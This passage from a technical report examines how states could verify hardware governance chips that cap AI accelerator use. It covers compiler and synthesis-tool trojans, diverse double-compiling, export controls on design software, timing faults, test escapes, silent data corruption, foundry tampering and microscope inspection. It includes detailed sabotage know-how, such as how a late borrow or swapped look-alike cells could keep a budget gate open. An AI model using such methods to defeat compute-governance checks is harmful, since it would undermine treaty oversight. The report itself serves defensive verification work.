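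These cases show that attackers consider development tools worth attacking. The lack of a known attack on chip design tools is only weak evidence that none has happened. An investigator can copy a suspicious program and study it on any computer, whereas finding an altered circuit may require a microscope and a trustworthy netlist to compare it with. Still, there may have been none, because most saboteurs have easier options, such as attacking a chip's firmware.

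### Diverse double-compiling

Thompson's attack works because the victim has only one compiler. In 1998 Henry Spencer suggested using a second compiler to check the first. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2005) worked out the idea in detail and demonstrated it. Let A be the suspect compiler's binary, s the source code it was supposedly compiled from, and T a different compiler for the same language.

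| Step | Compiler used | Source compiled | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regeneration check | A | s | A again, bit for bit |
| Stage 1 | T | s | B, a different binary that behaves like A |
| Stage 2 | B | s | A again, bit for bit |

The regeneration check shows only that A can reproduce itself. Thompson's altered compiler would have failed it because of the extra byte, but a version without that bug would pass. In stage 1, T translates the source s into its own style of machine code, perhaps even for another type of processor, so B will look completely different from A. But if s is really A's source, B and A are translations of the same program and must produce the same output from the same input. In stage 2, B is therefore given the input from which A reproduced itself, and the output should be A.

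If A contains a hidden change that is not in s, the result of stage 2 will not match A, because A never runs in stages 1 and 2 and so cannot insert the change. Both of the binaries being compared come from the same source code, s. Wheeler emphasises that the method does not require two different compilers to give the same output, and he has found the mistaken belief that it does hard to correct.

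Wheeler's argument rests on four assumptions:

1. T and the computers used for the test contain nothing that would insert the same hidden change. They may be malicious in other ways.
2. T and A interpret every construct in s in the same way.
3. The options and other inputs that affect the output are the same in the regeneration check and in stage 2.
4. The compiler that s describes always produces the same output from the same input.

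Wheeler's first test, on a small C compiler called tcc, failed because the second and fourth assumptions did not hold. He used the much larger compiler GCC as T. One mismatch between the binaries came from a bug in tcc, which did not extend the sign of an 8-bit number correctly, the same kind of mistake that testers later found in synthesis tools. The other came from two unused bytes in a stored number, which tcc never set, so their values depended on the environment. After Wheeler worked around both problems, the binaries matched exactly. The test showed that the method was practical, but it provided little diversity because GCC had also built the first copy of tcc.

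A match proves only that the binary corresponds to its source. If the source contains a trojan, so does the binary, but a reviewer can find it by reading the source. To satisfy the first assumption, Wheeler recommends a compiler that shares no ancestry with A, preferably one written long before A and running on a different type of computer. The defender can also choose T after the attacker has acted, so the attacker would have to guess the choice or subvert every plausible candidate.

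Wheeler knows of one public application of the technique besides his own. Volunteers who rebuild an entire operating system from the small C compiler in GNU Mes applied it to that compiler and got identical binaries on three Linux distributions with three versions of GCC. Wheeler welcomes this but notes that the three systems share many components, so the result adds only limited confidence.

### Checking a synthesis tool

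Synthesis tools do not compile themselves, so the 2005 procedure does not apply to them directly. But Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, extended it to compilers built by a different compiler, and synthesis tools are built the same way. To check a copy of Yosys built with GCC, an engineer would compile GCC's source with an unrelated compiler, use the resulting GCC to compile Yosys's source, and compare the new binary with the copy in use. If they match, no altered C++ compiler has changed this copy of Yosys.

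This requires the source code of Yosys and GCC, which is public, but Synopsys and Cadence do not publish theirs. Wheeler suggests that a trusted organisation could test a proprietary program in confidence and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the correct binary. An American agency could perhaps do this for Design Compiler, but its fingerprint would hardly reassure China. Even if the test succeeded, the program's very large source code might itself contain a trojan.

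Checking the netlist is easier than checking the tool. Two synthesis tools given the same Verilog will choose and arrange gates differently, so a bit-for-bit comparison of their netlists would almost always fail. The netlists should still behave the same way, and an equivalence checker can prove that they do.

Wheeler considered compiling the same source with two compilers and proving the two binaries equivalent, but rejected the approach because he judged such proofs very difficult. For circuits, these proofs are routine because a checker can compare two netlists register by register. The approach is therefore the most practical defence for chips.

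### Repeating the run and opening the tools

Several precautions reduce the risk before anyone checks the final netlist. The simplest is a reproducible run, in which two parties give the same version of a tool the same Verilog, gate library and settings on separate computers, then compare the output files. They have to remove timestamps and fix the random seed, because placement programs often make random choices.

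A reproducible run would catch the equivalent of XcodeGhost, where the victims had a counterfeit copy of Xcode, and would also catch an intruder's changes to the software at one company. It would not catch a change in every copy the supplier sends out, because both parties would get the same wrong netlist. To catch that, they need access to the tool's source code or a check that doesn't depend on the tool.

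Yosys, which synthesizes designs, and OpenROAD, which places and routes them, are open source, so two states could read the code, build the programs themselves and repeat each other's runs. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) proposes a similar approach for secure processors, with open designs and a way to verify that each physical chip matches its design, so that users don't have to trust the manufacturer.

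The layout step also needs a process design kit, the files in which a foundry describes its gates, layers and rules. The best-known open kits are for old processes, SkyWater's and IHP's at 130 nanometres and GlobalFoundries' at 180. TSMC makes Nvidia's current accelerators on processes several generations newer, and the kits for those are confidential. OpenROAD can work with newer kits, but users who have signed a confidentiality agreement cannot publish the files that outsiders would need to repeat the run.

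A separate governance chip could use an old process and an entirely open toolchain, but a run gate inside the accelerator could not. The run gate's designers could publish the Verilog and perhaps the netlist, but an outsider would have to accept TSMC's description of what each logic gate does, unless TSMC agreed to release that part of its design kit.

Another precaution is to avoid giving any single tool the complete design. *TPAD* (2015) describes chips with extra circuitry to detect trojans. Engineers synthesise the main design and the detection circuitry separately, and a trusted script assigns them to different areas of the chip. A malicious tool working on one part has no information about the other, so it can't easily make a change that the detection circuitry will miss. Engineers must switch off retiming, the optimisation that moves registers, because the two parts have to stay in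 step.

For the run gate, this would mean synthesizing the second budget register in a separate run. That would also solve the earlier problem of the tool merging the two registers, because each run would contain only one of them. The approach would require extra circuitry and would add the script that joins the parts to the trusted base, though that script may be short enough for both states to read.

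Engineers can also rewrite the Verilog before synthesis without changing its meaning, for instance by renaming signals and reordering independent lines. Wheeler recommends the same for compilers, because a compromised tool has to detect the code it targets and may miss it if the source looks different. He also warns that an attacker can prepare for this by building in several ways to detect the same target, so rewriting is an easy extra precaution but can't replace a proof.

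### Two suppliers and the final netlist

A stronger precaution is to synthesize the design with tools from two unrelated suppliers and prove the two netlists equivalent. An attacker would then have to compromise both tools and make both produce the same wrong behaviour. The comparison program can also be simple, because it only has to read lists of gates, not the full Verilog language.

However, it is hard to know whether two suppliers are unrelated. Verific licenses its Verilog parser to many tool makers, including YosysHQ for its commercial version of Yosys. If both synthesis tools contain this parser, an alteration to it could put the same error in both netlists. The makers of a governance chip should therefore ask each supplier which outside components its tool contains.

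They can avoid most of these questions by proving the rule on the netlist itself. An engineer can add the same two proof counters to the run gate's netlist and use a solver to prove that u + b = g holds there too. This shows that every sequence in B(netlist) obeys the rule, without going through B(RTL). The result therefore doesn't depend on whether the synthesis tool was compromised or whether anyone misread the Verilog.

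The trusted base for this step is then the rule, the descriptions of the gates and the program that checks the proof. Thompson's attack could also compromise that program, but it is much easier to protect because, with certificates, it can be small enough for each state to write its own version, compile it with several compilers and run it on old computers. Wheeler's point about timing also applies. If the makers fix the netlist before the inspectors choose their checkers, an attacker can't test the alteration against those checkers in advance.

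The engineer has to check the final netlist, after placement and routing. Inspectors should also account for every flip-flop that has no counterpart in the Verilog, since the proof would not reveal an added circuit that leaks a key. A direct proof on the netlist is probably too difficult for the full guarantee processor, so inspectors would have to rely on equivalence checking against the RTL.

### Who supplies the tools

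TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly to Slash 10% of Workforce After $35 Billion Ansys Acquisition* (2025) gives a forecast of the world EDA market for 2025:

| Supplier | Share |
|---|---|
| Cadence | 32% |
| Synopsys | 30% |
| Siemens | 13% |
| All others | 25% |

The order of the top two is uncertain. Yicai Global's *Chinese Chip Design Software Stocks Jump as Synopsys, Cadence Weigh Impact* attributes the same three percentages for 2021 to TrendForce but puts Synopsys first. In both versions, the three companies have about three-quarters of the market. They also have more than 70% of the market in China, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025).

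Revenue shares probably understate how much the most advanced chips depend on these companies, since one project may use tools from all three. SemiAnalysis' *EDA Market Primer* credits Synopsys with a "100% advanced node share", which presumably means every leading-edge design uses at least one of its products. ABI Research reports that TSMC is working with the same three suppliers to certify its latest design flows, and that Nvidia invested $2 billion in Synopsys in December 2025. A regulator would have to consider that investment if it wanted a governance chip's toolchain to be independent of the accelerator's maker.

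Synopsys and Cadence are American. Siemens is German, but its EDA business is based in the United States, and in 2025 all three had to follow the same American order. On 23 May, the Commerce Department notified Siemens of new controls, according to *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025), by the head of Siemens' software business. Siemens then restricted access to the affected products. The department sent letters to the three suppliers instead of publishing a general rule. The letter to Cadence required a licence to export design software if any party to the transaction was in China, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025). Synopsys' sales to China were nearly $1 billion in its 2024 financial year, about 16% of its total sales.

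The restriction lasted about six weeks. Caixin Global's *US Lifts Export Ban on Chip Design Software to China Amid Trade Thaw* (2025) describes talks in London in early June and a framework that China's commerce ministry set out on 27 June. Synopsys (2025) announced on 2 July that the department had withdrawn its letter with immediate effect, and the other two suppliers soon confirmed the same. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal* (2025) presents the reversal as part of a deal in which both countries eased restrictions on critical technologies. TechSpot's *US lifts chip design software export ban to China* notes that the department had given no public reason but the timing matched an agreement on rare earths.

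Older controls on particular customers remained in force. On 28 July the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce Department agency that had sent the letters, fined Cadence $95 million for illegal exports. Cadence admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly transferred technology to organisations including China's National University of Defense Technology.

China is developing its own design tools, but outsiders have little evidence of how good they are. Xataka's *El último eslabón que le faltaba a Huawei para prescindir de Occidente*, a Spanish article from June 2026, reports a claim by Qiyunfang, a subsidiary of SiCarrier and Huawei, that more than 20,000 engineers use its software. Nobody has verified the figure independently. Another company, SEIDA, promised mask-correction software for early 2024 and has since dropped out of the news. Researchers at Peking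 University have shown a prototype tool that places and routes circuits stacked in several layers, and they report 30% less wiring in early tests. The main aim of these efforts is to design competitive chips without American software.

### Two states and one chip

In 2025 the United States cut off China's supply of design tools at short notice, then restored it as part of a trade deal. This does not show that any government has ordered a supplier to alter a tool, but China could not easily rule that out, because the suppliers keep their source code secret and operate under American law. The United States would have the same difficulty with a tool from a Huawei subsidiary, especially since Huawei also makes AI accelerators.

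A cut-off would affect inspection as well as design. Chinese inspectors who relied on an equivalence checker from Synopsys or Cadence could lose access to it during a dispute, perhaps when a new version of the governance chip needed approval. An agreement should therefore not depend on any checking program that one side can withdraw. Each state would need a copy that it can build and run without a supplier's permission.

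Having a Chinese company design the chip would not remove American control either. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, foundries and packaging companies anywhere need a US licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that authorized status depends partly on where the designer has its headquarters, and China is not an eligible location. The rule would probably cover an accelerator with a built-in run gate, but it might well not cover a small governance chip made on an old process.

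The two states could let an American supplier's synthesis tool produce the netlist without agreeing that the tool is trustworthy, provided that both receive the Verilog, the final netlist and the gate descriptions before tape-out. Each would check the netlist with its own software, and the layout would go to the foundry only after both had accepted it and recorded its fingerprint. China's weakness in design tools would matter much less, because a program that checks a few thousand gates is far easier to write than one that produces a competitive leading-edge layout.

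This works best if the governance chip is separate. If the run gate is inside the accelerator, a compromised tool could leave the gate correct but alter the circuits around it so that part of the accelerator no longer depends on `enable`. Inspectors would then need the netlist of at least the accelerator's clock network to confirm that no computing unit can run while the gate is closed. Nvidia is unlikely to give that netlist to a foreign government, and the same commercial tools produced its clock network.

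## From the final layout to the manufactured chip

Two states can each prove that the run gate's final netlist obeys its rule, but their proofs assume that logic gates switch instantly and wires are perfect. Real gates take time to switch, and a foundry has to build them. The remaining steps all rely on models of physics or of the factory, and if a model is wrong, a faulty chip can pass its checks.

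| Step | What it relies on | What can happen if that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Placement and routing | Outlines of the gates and their connection points | A wire misses its gate or touches a neighbour |
| Clock network | Delays of the buffers and wires that carry the clock | Flip-flops store their values at different moments, and some store wrong ones |
| Test circuitry | A lock that keeps test mode off in normal use | Someone writes a new number into `budget` |
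| Timing analysis | The cell library and calculated wire delays | A late signal passes the check |
| Design-rule check | The foundry's minimum widths and spacings | Wires break or touch on some copies |
| Layout-versus-schematic check | Rules for recognising transistors in the shapes | A wrong circuit appears to match the netlist |
| Mask correction | A simulation of how the shapes will print | Printed shapes are too thin or too wide |
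| Fabrication | Measurements from earlier wafers | Transistors are slower or leakier than the library allows |
| Factory test | A list of possible faults | Defective chips pass |

Reddi and Tschand note in *Week 13*, a post for a chip design course, that equivalence checking can't account for effects that first appear in the layout or the factory.

### A signal that arrives late

Timing software adds up the delays along each path from one flip-flop to the next and compares each total with the length of a clock cycle. Like a formal proof, it covers every number the registers can hold, because it doesn't rely on test values. At 1.5 GHz, a cycle lasts 667 picoseconds. If the slowest path through the run gate's subtractor took, say, 590 picoseconds, the design would pass with 77 picoseconds to spare.

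The 590-picosecond figure depends on two models. One is the cell library, in which the foundry lists the delay of each gate at various voltages, temperatures and transistor speeds. The other is a program that estimates the delay of each wire from its shape and its neighbours. If the real path is 14% slower than the models predict, it takes 673 picoseconds, and the register stores a value before the subtractor has finished.

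Subtraction is slowest when a borrow crosses many bit positions. During a ninety-day licence, the longest borrow happens after about 20 days, when `budget` reaches 2⁵³. The next value should be 2⁵³ − 1, so bit 53 has to change from 1 to 0 and every bit below it from 0 to 1. If only the change to bit 53 arrives late, the register stores 2⁵⁴ − 1, and the remaining allowance jumps from 70 days to 139. The budget then counts down to 2⁵³ and jumps again, so the gate never closes. The netlist is correct, and an inspector who watched the chip for two weeks would see it count correctly.

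A signal can also arrive too early and replace a value before the next flip-flop has stored it. Slowing the clock fixes late signals but not early ones.

A path that meets its deadline in the timing report can be slower in the finished chip. Manufacturing varies, and Bellemare notes that even two identical transistors react differently to the same voltage. The supply voltage also dips when many circuits start at once. The run gate could cause such a dip, because the whole accelerator starts to draw current when `enable` goes high. Transistors also slow down with age. If each of these three effects slowed the subtractor by 5%, the path would still meet its deadline with any two, but all three together would take it to 683 picoseconds and make it miss the deadline.

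*ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026), a study of faulty servers at Google, explains that designers include voltage and speed margins to prevent errors from ageing. The run gate can have unusually large margins, because faster gates for a 64-bit subtractor cost almost nothing. Auditors should also read the list of timing exceptions. Engineers use these to exclude a path from the timing check or to allow it two cycles instead of one, and a wrong exception for `budget` would hide the late borrow.

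### Checking the shapes

The layout-versus-schematic check does for the layout roughly what an equivalence checker does for the netlist. A program finds the transistors by looking for certain overlapping shapes, follows the metal between them, and compares the resulting circuit with the netlist. The comparison is exact, so it should catch a missing wire or an added gate.

The designers' final layout may not show everything on the chip. Some suppliers of memories and other ready-made blocks give designers only an outline with connection points, and the foundry inserts the full shapes later. The designers can check that their wires reach the right points, but not what the block contains. If the memory that records used licences came from such a supplier, inspectors would need to see the full shapes the foundry inserted.

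The design-rule check compares the layout with the foundry's minimum widths, spacings and overlaps. These rules summarise the foundry's experience of which shapes it can make reliably, so a layout can obey them all and still contain a pattern that prints badly. A broken wire is usually easy to detect, but one that is too narrow in one place may work at first, then slow down or fail after months of use.

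Mask correction relies on a model of the light, the lenses and the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The foundry adjusts this model using measurements from test wafers. If the model is wrong about a particular pattern, the error tends to recur at the same place on every copy of the chip.

Open-source programs such as Magic and KLayout can run the first two checks, but a state would also need the foundry's rule files to repeat them. These files are part of the process design kit, which TSMC keeps confidential for its newer processes. The mask-correction model would be even harder to obtain, because it reveals much about how a foundry achieves its results.

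### What a factory test covers

To generate test patterns, a program needs a list of faults to look for. In the simplest list, each fault is one wire permanently stuck at 0 or 1. Test coverage is the percentage of the listed faults that at least one pattern would reveal.

In the two-bit run gate, `enable` is b₁ OR b₀. Three wires can each be stuck at either value, which makes six faults:

| Fault | Budgets (b₁b₀) that reveal it |
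|---|---|
| b₁ stuck at 0 | 10 |
| b₁ stuck at 1 | 00 |
| b₀ stuck at 0 | 01 |
| b₀ stuck at 1 | 00 |
| `enable` stuck at 0 | 01, 10 or 11 |
| `enable` stuck at 1 | 00 |

The patterns 00, 01 and 10 together reveal all six faults, which is 100% coverage. Without 00, coverage falls to 50%, because the test misses the three faults that hold the gate open when the budget is empty. A test that only runs the accelerator with a valid licence would miss the same three.

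The full run gate needs few test patterns. If its 64 budget bits feed a tree of 63 two-input OR gates, there are 127 wires and 254 possible faults. A tester can detect all of them with 65 patterns, one with every bit at 0 and 64 that each have a single, different bit at 1. It can load these patterns directly through the scan chains, without waiting for the budget to count down.

But tests that detect every stuck-at fault can still miss other defects. Suppose a speck of metal connects `enable` to a neighbouring wire, so that `enable` goes high whenever the neighbour does. The pattern 00 reveals this only if the neighbour is at 1 during the test. Or suppose a weak transistor makes `enable` fall too slowly. A slow test would miss this, because `enable` would reach the right value before the test reads it.

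Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, describe this as a general problem. They call stuck-at faults a grossly inaccurate model of real defects. They cite an estimate that, when tests detect a chip with defects that don't depend on timing, the listed faults can't explain the detection in more than 90% of cases. The tests therefore work largely by luck, since a pattern aimed at one fault often disturbs another nearby.

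More realistic fault lists, such as those covering slow transitions or defects inside gates, depend on data about real defects that is hard to get. Some defects appear only at particular combinations of voltage, frequency and temperature, and testing every combination would take far too long. According to Mitra and colleagues, manufacturers often consider more than several minutes of testing per chip impractical.

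### Processors that silently compute wrong results

Companies with very large fleets of processors have the best evidence of how many defective chips pass factory tests. Mitra and colleagues, writing about Google's data centres, estimate that about 5,000 chips per million turn out to be defective after passing these tests, whereas the industry expects 100 to 500 or fewer. About 1,000 per million cause silent data corruption, in which a program finishes with a wrong result and no sign of an error.

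*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes an example from Facebook, where a database kept losing files. The software calculated each file's size before decompressing it, but one machine sometimes got zero and skipped the file. After a long search, the engineers traced the fault to core 59 of one processor. It correctly calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵² as 142, but gave 0 for 1.1⁵³, which should be 156. The machine's logs showed nothing wrong. Tests across hundreds of thousands of Facebook's machines found hundreds of faulty processors.

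Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) reported a similar problem at Google the same year. In *Cores that don't count*, they found a few unreliable cores per several thousand machines. Meta (2025) put silent corruption at about one device in a thousand, compared with about one in a million for bit flips caused by radiation. The two companies developed their tests separately, and their estimates agree well. Vavelidou and colleagues also give one in a thousand, but they take the figure from earlier reports, and several of them also worked on Mitra's paper.

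Newer chips don't seem to be much better. Mitra and colleagues report rates of 318 to 1,857 corrupting chips per million across 11 computing platforms, made on processes from 22 down to 5 nanometres, with no clear improvement over four generations. These are minimum figures, because better tests keep finding more faulty chips, and faults in older platforms have had more time to show up.

A permanent fault can be hard to find because it doesn't always produce the same error. Vavelidou and colleagues showed this in a simulation of the CVA6 processor. They forced one signal permanently high, so the processor always treated the first input of an instruction as ready. When they ran the same multiplication twice, the first run used 0 because the real input had not arrived, and the second used the correct input.

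Their tool, ITHICA, uses this inconsistency by repeating individual instructions inside ordinary programs and comparing the results. They ran it on more than 3,000 servers that Google suspected or knew to be faulty. It identified 100 defective ones, and its checks caught 39% more than the programs' existing checks on final results. Only one of the defective servers they analysed produced its error in a test of a single instruction. The others produced errors only when running longer sequences, in some cases a whole program.

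AI accelerators have the same problem. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters and found that standard stress tests missed more than 60% of such devices. In one case, engineers restarted a training run ten times from the same saved state, and a faulty GPU made the model's error rate jump in six of the runs, at different steps. Some GPUs gave wrong results only for certain types of number or ranges of values. Temperatures, clock speeds and memory error counts all looked normal.

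The wrong values often look normal too. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), from Nvidia and two universities, simulated stuck-at faults in the gates of a data-centre GPU, using more than three million hours of simulator time. Only about 1% of the silent errors produced an infinity or an invalid number, which software can easily detect. The exact percentage may not apply to real defects, because the stuck-at model describes them badly, but Zheng and colleagues also found errors smaller than a thousandth in one of their real GPUs.

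It is less clear when the faults arise. At ByteDance, tests before deployment found 25% of the cases. Another 25% appeared within two months of deployment, 10% within six months and 40% after about a year. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the GPUs wore out, and the manufacturer's analysis suggested that heavy use had gradually changed the resistance of some circuits. Mitra and colleagues attribute many late failures to weak spots that were present from the start and got worse. They think these failures come too soon for normal ageing to be the usual cause.

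The ByteDance dates record when somebody noticed an error. A GPU that rarely fails could have been defective for a year before that, so the dates don't show whether it deteriorated in use or was defective from the start. The reported increase in error rates over time is better evidence of deterioration, but a worsening manufacturing defect would produce the same pattern. In either case, a governance chip that passes every test at the factory may still fail later, so its makers should build in a way to repeat the tests. Amazon, Intel and Nvidia already have systems that run scan tests on chips in data centres. A run gate would need strong protection for such a system, since anyone with scan access could also rewrite the budget.

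Accidental defects are nevertheless a small threat to the run gate. Suppose escaped defects are spread evenly over an accelerator and the run gate takes up a millionth of its area. At Google's rate of 5,000 per million, about one accelerator in 200 million would have a defective run gate. If a guarantee processor took up a hundredth of the area, about one accelerator in 20,000 would have a defective guarantee processor. Neither rate would help an operator much, because a serious treaty violation would need thousands of chips.

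Silent errors in the accelerator could cause more trouble, because the guarantee processor is supposed to recheck some of the accelerator's work. Mitra and colleagues found that a typical defective accelerator produced one wrong output per 1,100 hours of checking. A data centre with 100,000 accelerators might have 100 such chips, and checking all their work would reveal about two wrong outputs a day. An honest operator would therefore fail some checks, so a dishonest one could blame its own failures on faulty chips.

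A treaty would need a rule for such cases, for example that the operator must hand over the chip and repeat the calculation on another. The second chip would have to perform the operations in the same order, because even healthy GPUs can give slightly different answers if they add numbers in a different order. ByteDance had to make its GPUs calculate in a fixed order before it could compare their results bit by bit. This changed the time per training step by less than 0.01%, so speed should not be an obstacle.

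### Design errors and manufacturing defects

Whether a fault comes from the design or the factory matters to a regulator because it determines how many chips have it. Vavelidou and colleagues distinguish logic and electrical bugs, which affect most or all chips of a design, from defects, which usually occur in different places on different chips.

| Kind of fault | Which chips have it | Example |
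|---|---|---|
| Logic bug | All | The Pentium's division table |
| Electrical bug | Most or all, but only at some voltages, speeds or temperatures | A subtractor whose borrow arrives late because the library is wrong |
| Manufacturing defect | Scattered individual chips | Probably Facebook's core 59, since other cores of the same design gave the right answer |
| Wear | Individual chips, after use | Possibly many of ByteDance's GPUs |

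Nobody can classify every real case correctly. Google returns fewer than 10% of its detected defective chips to the manufacturers for analysis, choosing the ones that seem most informative. The manufacturers could not reproduce the fault in 36% of the returned chips. Mitra and colleagues say that some of these may have design bugs, and others may have been healthy chips in a system where a different chip failed. A further 29% failed tests they had once passed, and 28% had defects that the original tests did not cover. The remaining 7% suffered damage on the way. Most of the evidence points to manufacturing or wear, but the totals could include some design errors.

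Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator had a different kind of fault in 2024. Its yield, the share of manufactured chips that work, was too low. TechPowerUp quotes Nvidia as saying it had "executed a change to the Blackwell GPU mask to improve production yield". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, later said the chip was functional but had a design flaw that was "100% Nvidia's fault", according to TechCentral. heise's *Blackwell* reports that TSMC helped fix the flaw.

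So Blackwell had a design error, even though it looked like a manufacturing problem because some copies worked and others didn't. Nvidia has not explained the flaw in detail. Since the working chips behaved as intended and new masks produced more of them, the mistake was probably in the physical design, not the logic. A flawless proof about the RTL and a flawless equivalence check of the netlist could both have missed it. Factory tests did at least reject the bad copies, and Nvidia had a strong financial reason to investigate.

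If a governance chip needed a similar correction, the manufacturer might have to make new masks after two states had spent months approving the layout, and while customers were waiting. Nvidia also told investors that it had to produce low-yielding Blackwell chips to meet demand, so a manufacturer in this position might want to sell chips from both versions. The states should therefore approve each set of masks separately and record which chips came from which set. They would not have to start again, because if the manufacturer gave them both layouts, a program could list every changed shape, and the states could repeat the timing and layout-versus-schematic checks on the new version.

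### What the foundry can change

Bellemare lists the assumptions behind today's secure processors, and one is that the manufacturer builds the chip according to the design. The foundry is well placed to depart from the design because it holds the complete layout, makes the masks or orders them from a specialist, and controls the wafers for months.

The foundry also has legitimate reasons to alter the layout it receives. Besides correcting the masks, foundries commonly fill empty areas with unconnected pieces of metal, which help keep each layer flat when they polish the wafer. They also add alignment marks and put test circuits in the strips between chips, where the saw will cut. An inspector who compared the masks with the approved layout would find a huge number of differences, nearly all of them harmless.

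Researchers have shown that very small physical changes during manufacture can alter what a circuit does or weaken its security, and that the altered chip can still pass ordinary tests. No check of the RTL, the netlist or the layout can detect such a change, because those files are still correct. Bellemare quotes a warning that a single malicious employee could compromise a component that ends up in many products.

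Publishing the design makes tampering slightly easier for the foundry, since anyone who wanted to alter the run gate would know exactly which flip-flops hold `budget`. But keeping it secret would not help much, because the foundry usually knows what every gate in the library looks like and can reconstruct the netlist from the layout. Inspectors can't do their work without the design, so it seems better to publish it.

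A foundry that cheated would take a large risk. TSMC's business depends on customers who trust it with their most valuable designs, and a change to the masks would leave evidence in every chip made with them. Inspectors could find the change by imaging a few chips, if it was large enough to see. A change to only some of the wafers would be harder to find, because the inspectors would have to image one of the affected chips.

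The states can also test the chips themselves instead of relying on the foundry's results. Loading an empty budget and confirming that `enable` stays low takes almost no time, so they could do this for every chip before closing the test port. This test would reveal a run gate that is permanently open, whether by accident or on purpose, but not a trojan that waits for a trigger.

None of these checks protects the secret key that identifies the chip. Whoever loads the key during manufacture could keep a copy and later use it to impersonate the chip. Bellemare suggests that each chip instead derive its key from the random differences between its own transistors, which the manufacturer can neither predict nor control. The foundry would then have no key to copy, but it could still add a circuit that later reveals the key.

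## Inspecting finished chips

To find out whether a foundry has altered the run gate, inspectors have to examine the silicon. The most thorough method is to take a chip apart under an electron microscope and compare it with the layout. This destroys the chip, so inspectors can only use the method on a sample.

### Taking a chip apart

A laboratory first removes the package to expose the silicon. A scanning electron microscope can show details of a few nanometres, but only on the surface. The physicist Mirko Holler explains in the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* that electrons don't travel far enough into the material to show what lies underneath. The laboratory therefore has to photograph one layer, polish or etch it away, and repeat the process until it reaches the transistors. A technician who polishes too far destroys part of the evidence.

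There is a shortcut for checking the gates alone, which is to thin the chip from the back until the transistor layer appears. Each gate in a netlist is a standard cell, a small rectangle from the foundry's library with a fixed internal pattern. In the microscope, the cell's vias (the metal plugs that connect its transistors to the wires above) show up as bright dots. Software then compares the chip with the layout in four steps:

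1. It joins thousands of overlapping pictures into one large image.
2. It aligns this image with the layout, which gives the type, position and orientation of every cell.
3. It cuts out the picture of each cell and turns it the standard way round.
4. It compares the picture with a typical example of the type the layout specifies, and flags any mismatch for a person to check.

This inspection shows which gates the chip contains but not how the metal above connects them. If a foundry rerouted the wire carrying `enable` and left every gate alone, the chip would pass. To find such a change, inspectors also need images of the metal layers.

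The analysis takes little computing. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) needed under three hours on a laptop for a 90-nanometre chip and about 23 hours for a 28-nanometre one, plus two to four hours of manual review. Preparing and photographing the chip is the expensive part because, they write, it takes costly equipment and long operator hours, though they give no sum. In a conference talk, *Unlocking Hardware Security*, Walendy, e7p and Becker likewise say that imaging requires an advanced laboratory while ordinary computers can do the rest.

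### Forty planted changes

The most useful public test of this method is a 2023 case study called Red Team vs. Blue Team. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Thorben Moos had designed several chips during his doctoral research and had them manufactured, so the team had both the chips and their layouts. He could not alter the finished chips, so he altered the layout files instead, which makes no difference to a program that compares the two. His colleagues then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

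Puschner, Moos and colleagues list ten changes per chip in *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*. Six changes replaced a working cell with a different one of the same size, and four replaced filler cells, which only occupy gaps. The table combines the original results with those of Dorschel and colleagues, who reanalysed the same images with a new method. Their figures cover only the six replaced working cells on each chip.

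| Process | Changes found in 2023, of 10 | False alarms in 2023 | Working cells found in 2026, of 6 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 10 | 136 | 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 10 | 6 | 6 | over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 10 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 7 | 343 | 6 | 91 |

The 2023 team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were working cells on the 28-nanometre chip, so the method found only half of the six changes there that would have affected the logic. Dirt was part of the problem, since a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells at that size. Becker, one of the team's leaders, expects better results from a clean room and microscopes built for photographing chips.

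The false alarm rate was about one in 3,000, measured over more than 1.5 million cells. An inspector checking a run gate of a few hundred cells would usually see none. On a chip with a billion cells, the same rate would produce about 330,000 false alarms, and someone would have to look at each one.

Dorschel and colleagues compare only the positions of the vias. They average 50 examples of each cell type to remove noise, then check whether another type matches a given cell better than the one in the layout. The method found every replaced cell, but on the 65-nanometre chip it misclassified bright flecks as vias thousands of times. They say their method reduces false alarms on three of the four chips, although their figures show a reduction on only two. Finding every replaced cell is also weaker evidence than it would be in a blind test, because they developed the method on a dataset whose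 results were already published. They recommend using both methods, since the two tend to fail for different reasons.

No public test of this kind appears to have covered a process smaller than 28 nanometres, which is several generations older than those used for current AI accelerators.

### Cells that look the same

The 2023 team chose its replacement cells more or less at random, whereas a saboteur would choose cells that look like the originals. Dorschel and colleagues compared all pairs of cells with the same width but different functions. Five pairs in the 28-nanometre library had identical via patterns, as did one pair each in the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries. The 65-nanometre library had no identical pairs, although its closest pairs were nearly identical.

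The gates in most of these pairs give opposite outputs. An XOR gate looks like an XNOR gate, and a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, looks like an inverter. Dorschel and colleagues showed, in a design they never manufactured, that a few such swaps could disable a processor's security checks.

The two patterns are the same, so a sharper microscope would not tell them apart. Removing layers from the front would help with some pairs of cells but hardly at all with XOR and XNOR, whose contacts are in identical places. Techniques that reveal doping, the impurities that determine how each piece of silicon conducts, might distinguish the cells. They would also help catch a foundry that changes only the doping, which ordinary images don't show. But Dorschel and colleagues expect these techniques to be expensive and difficult to apply evenly across a whole chip.

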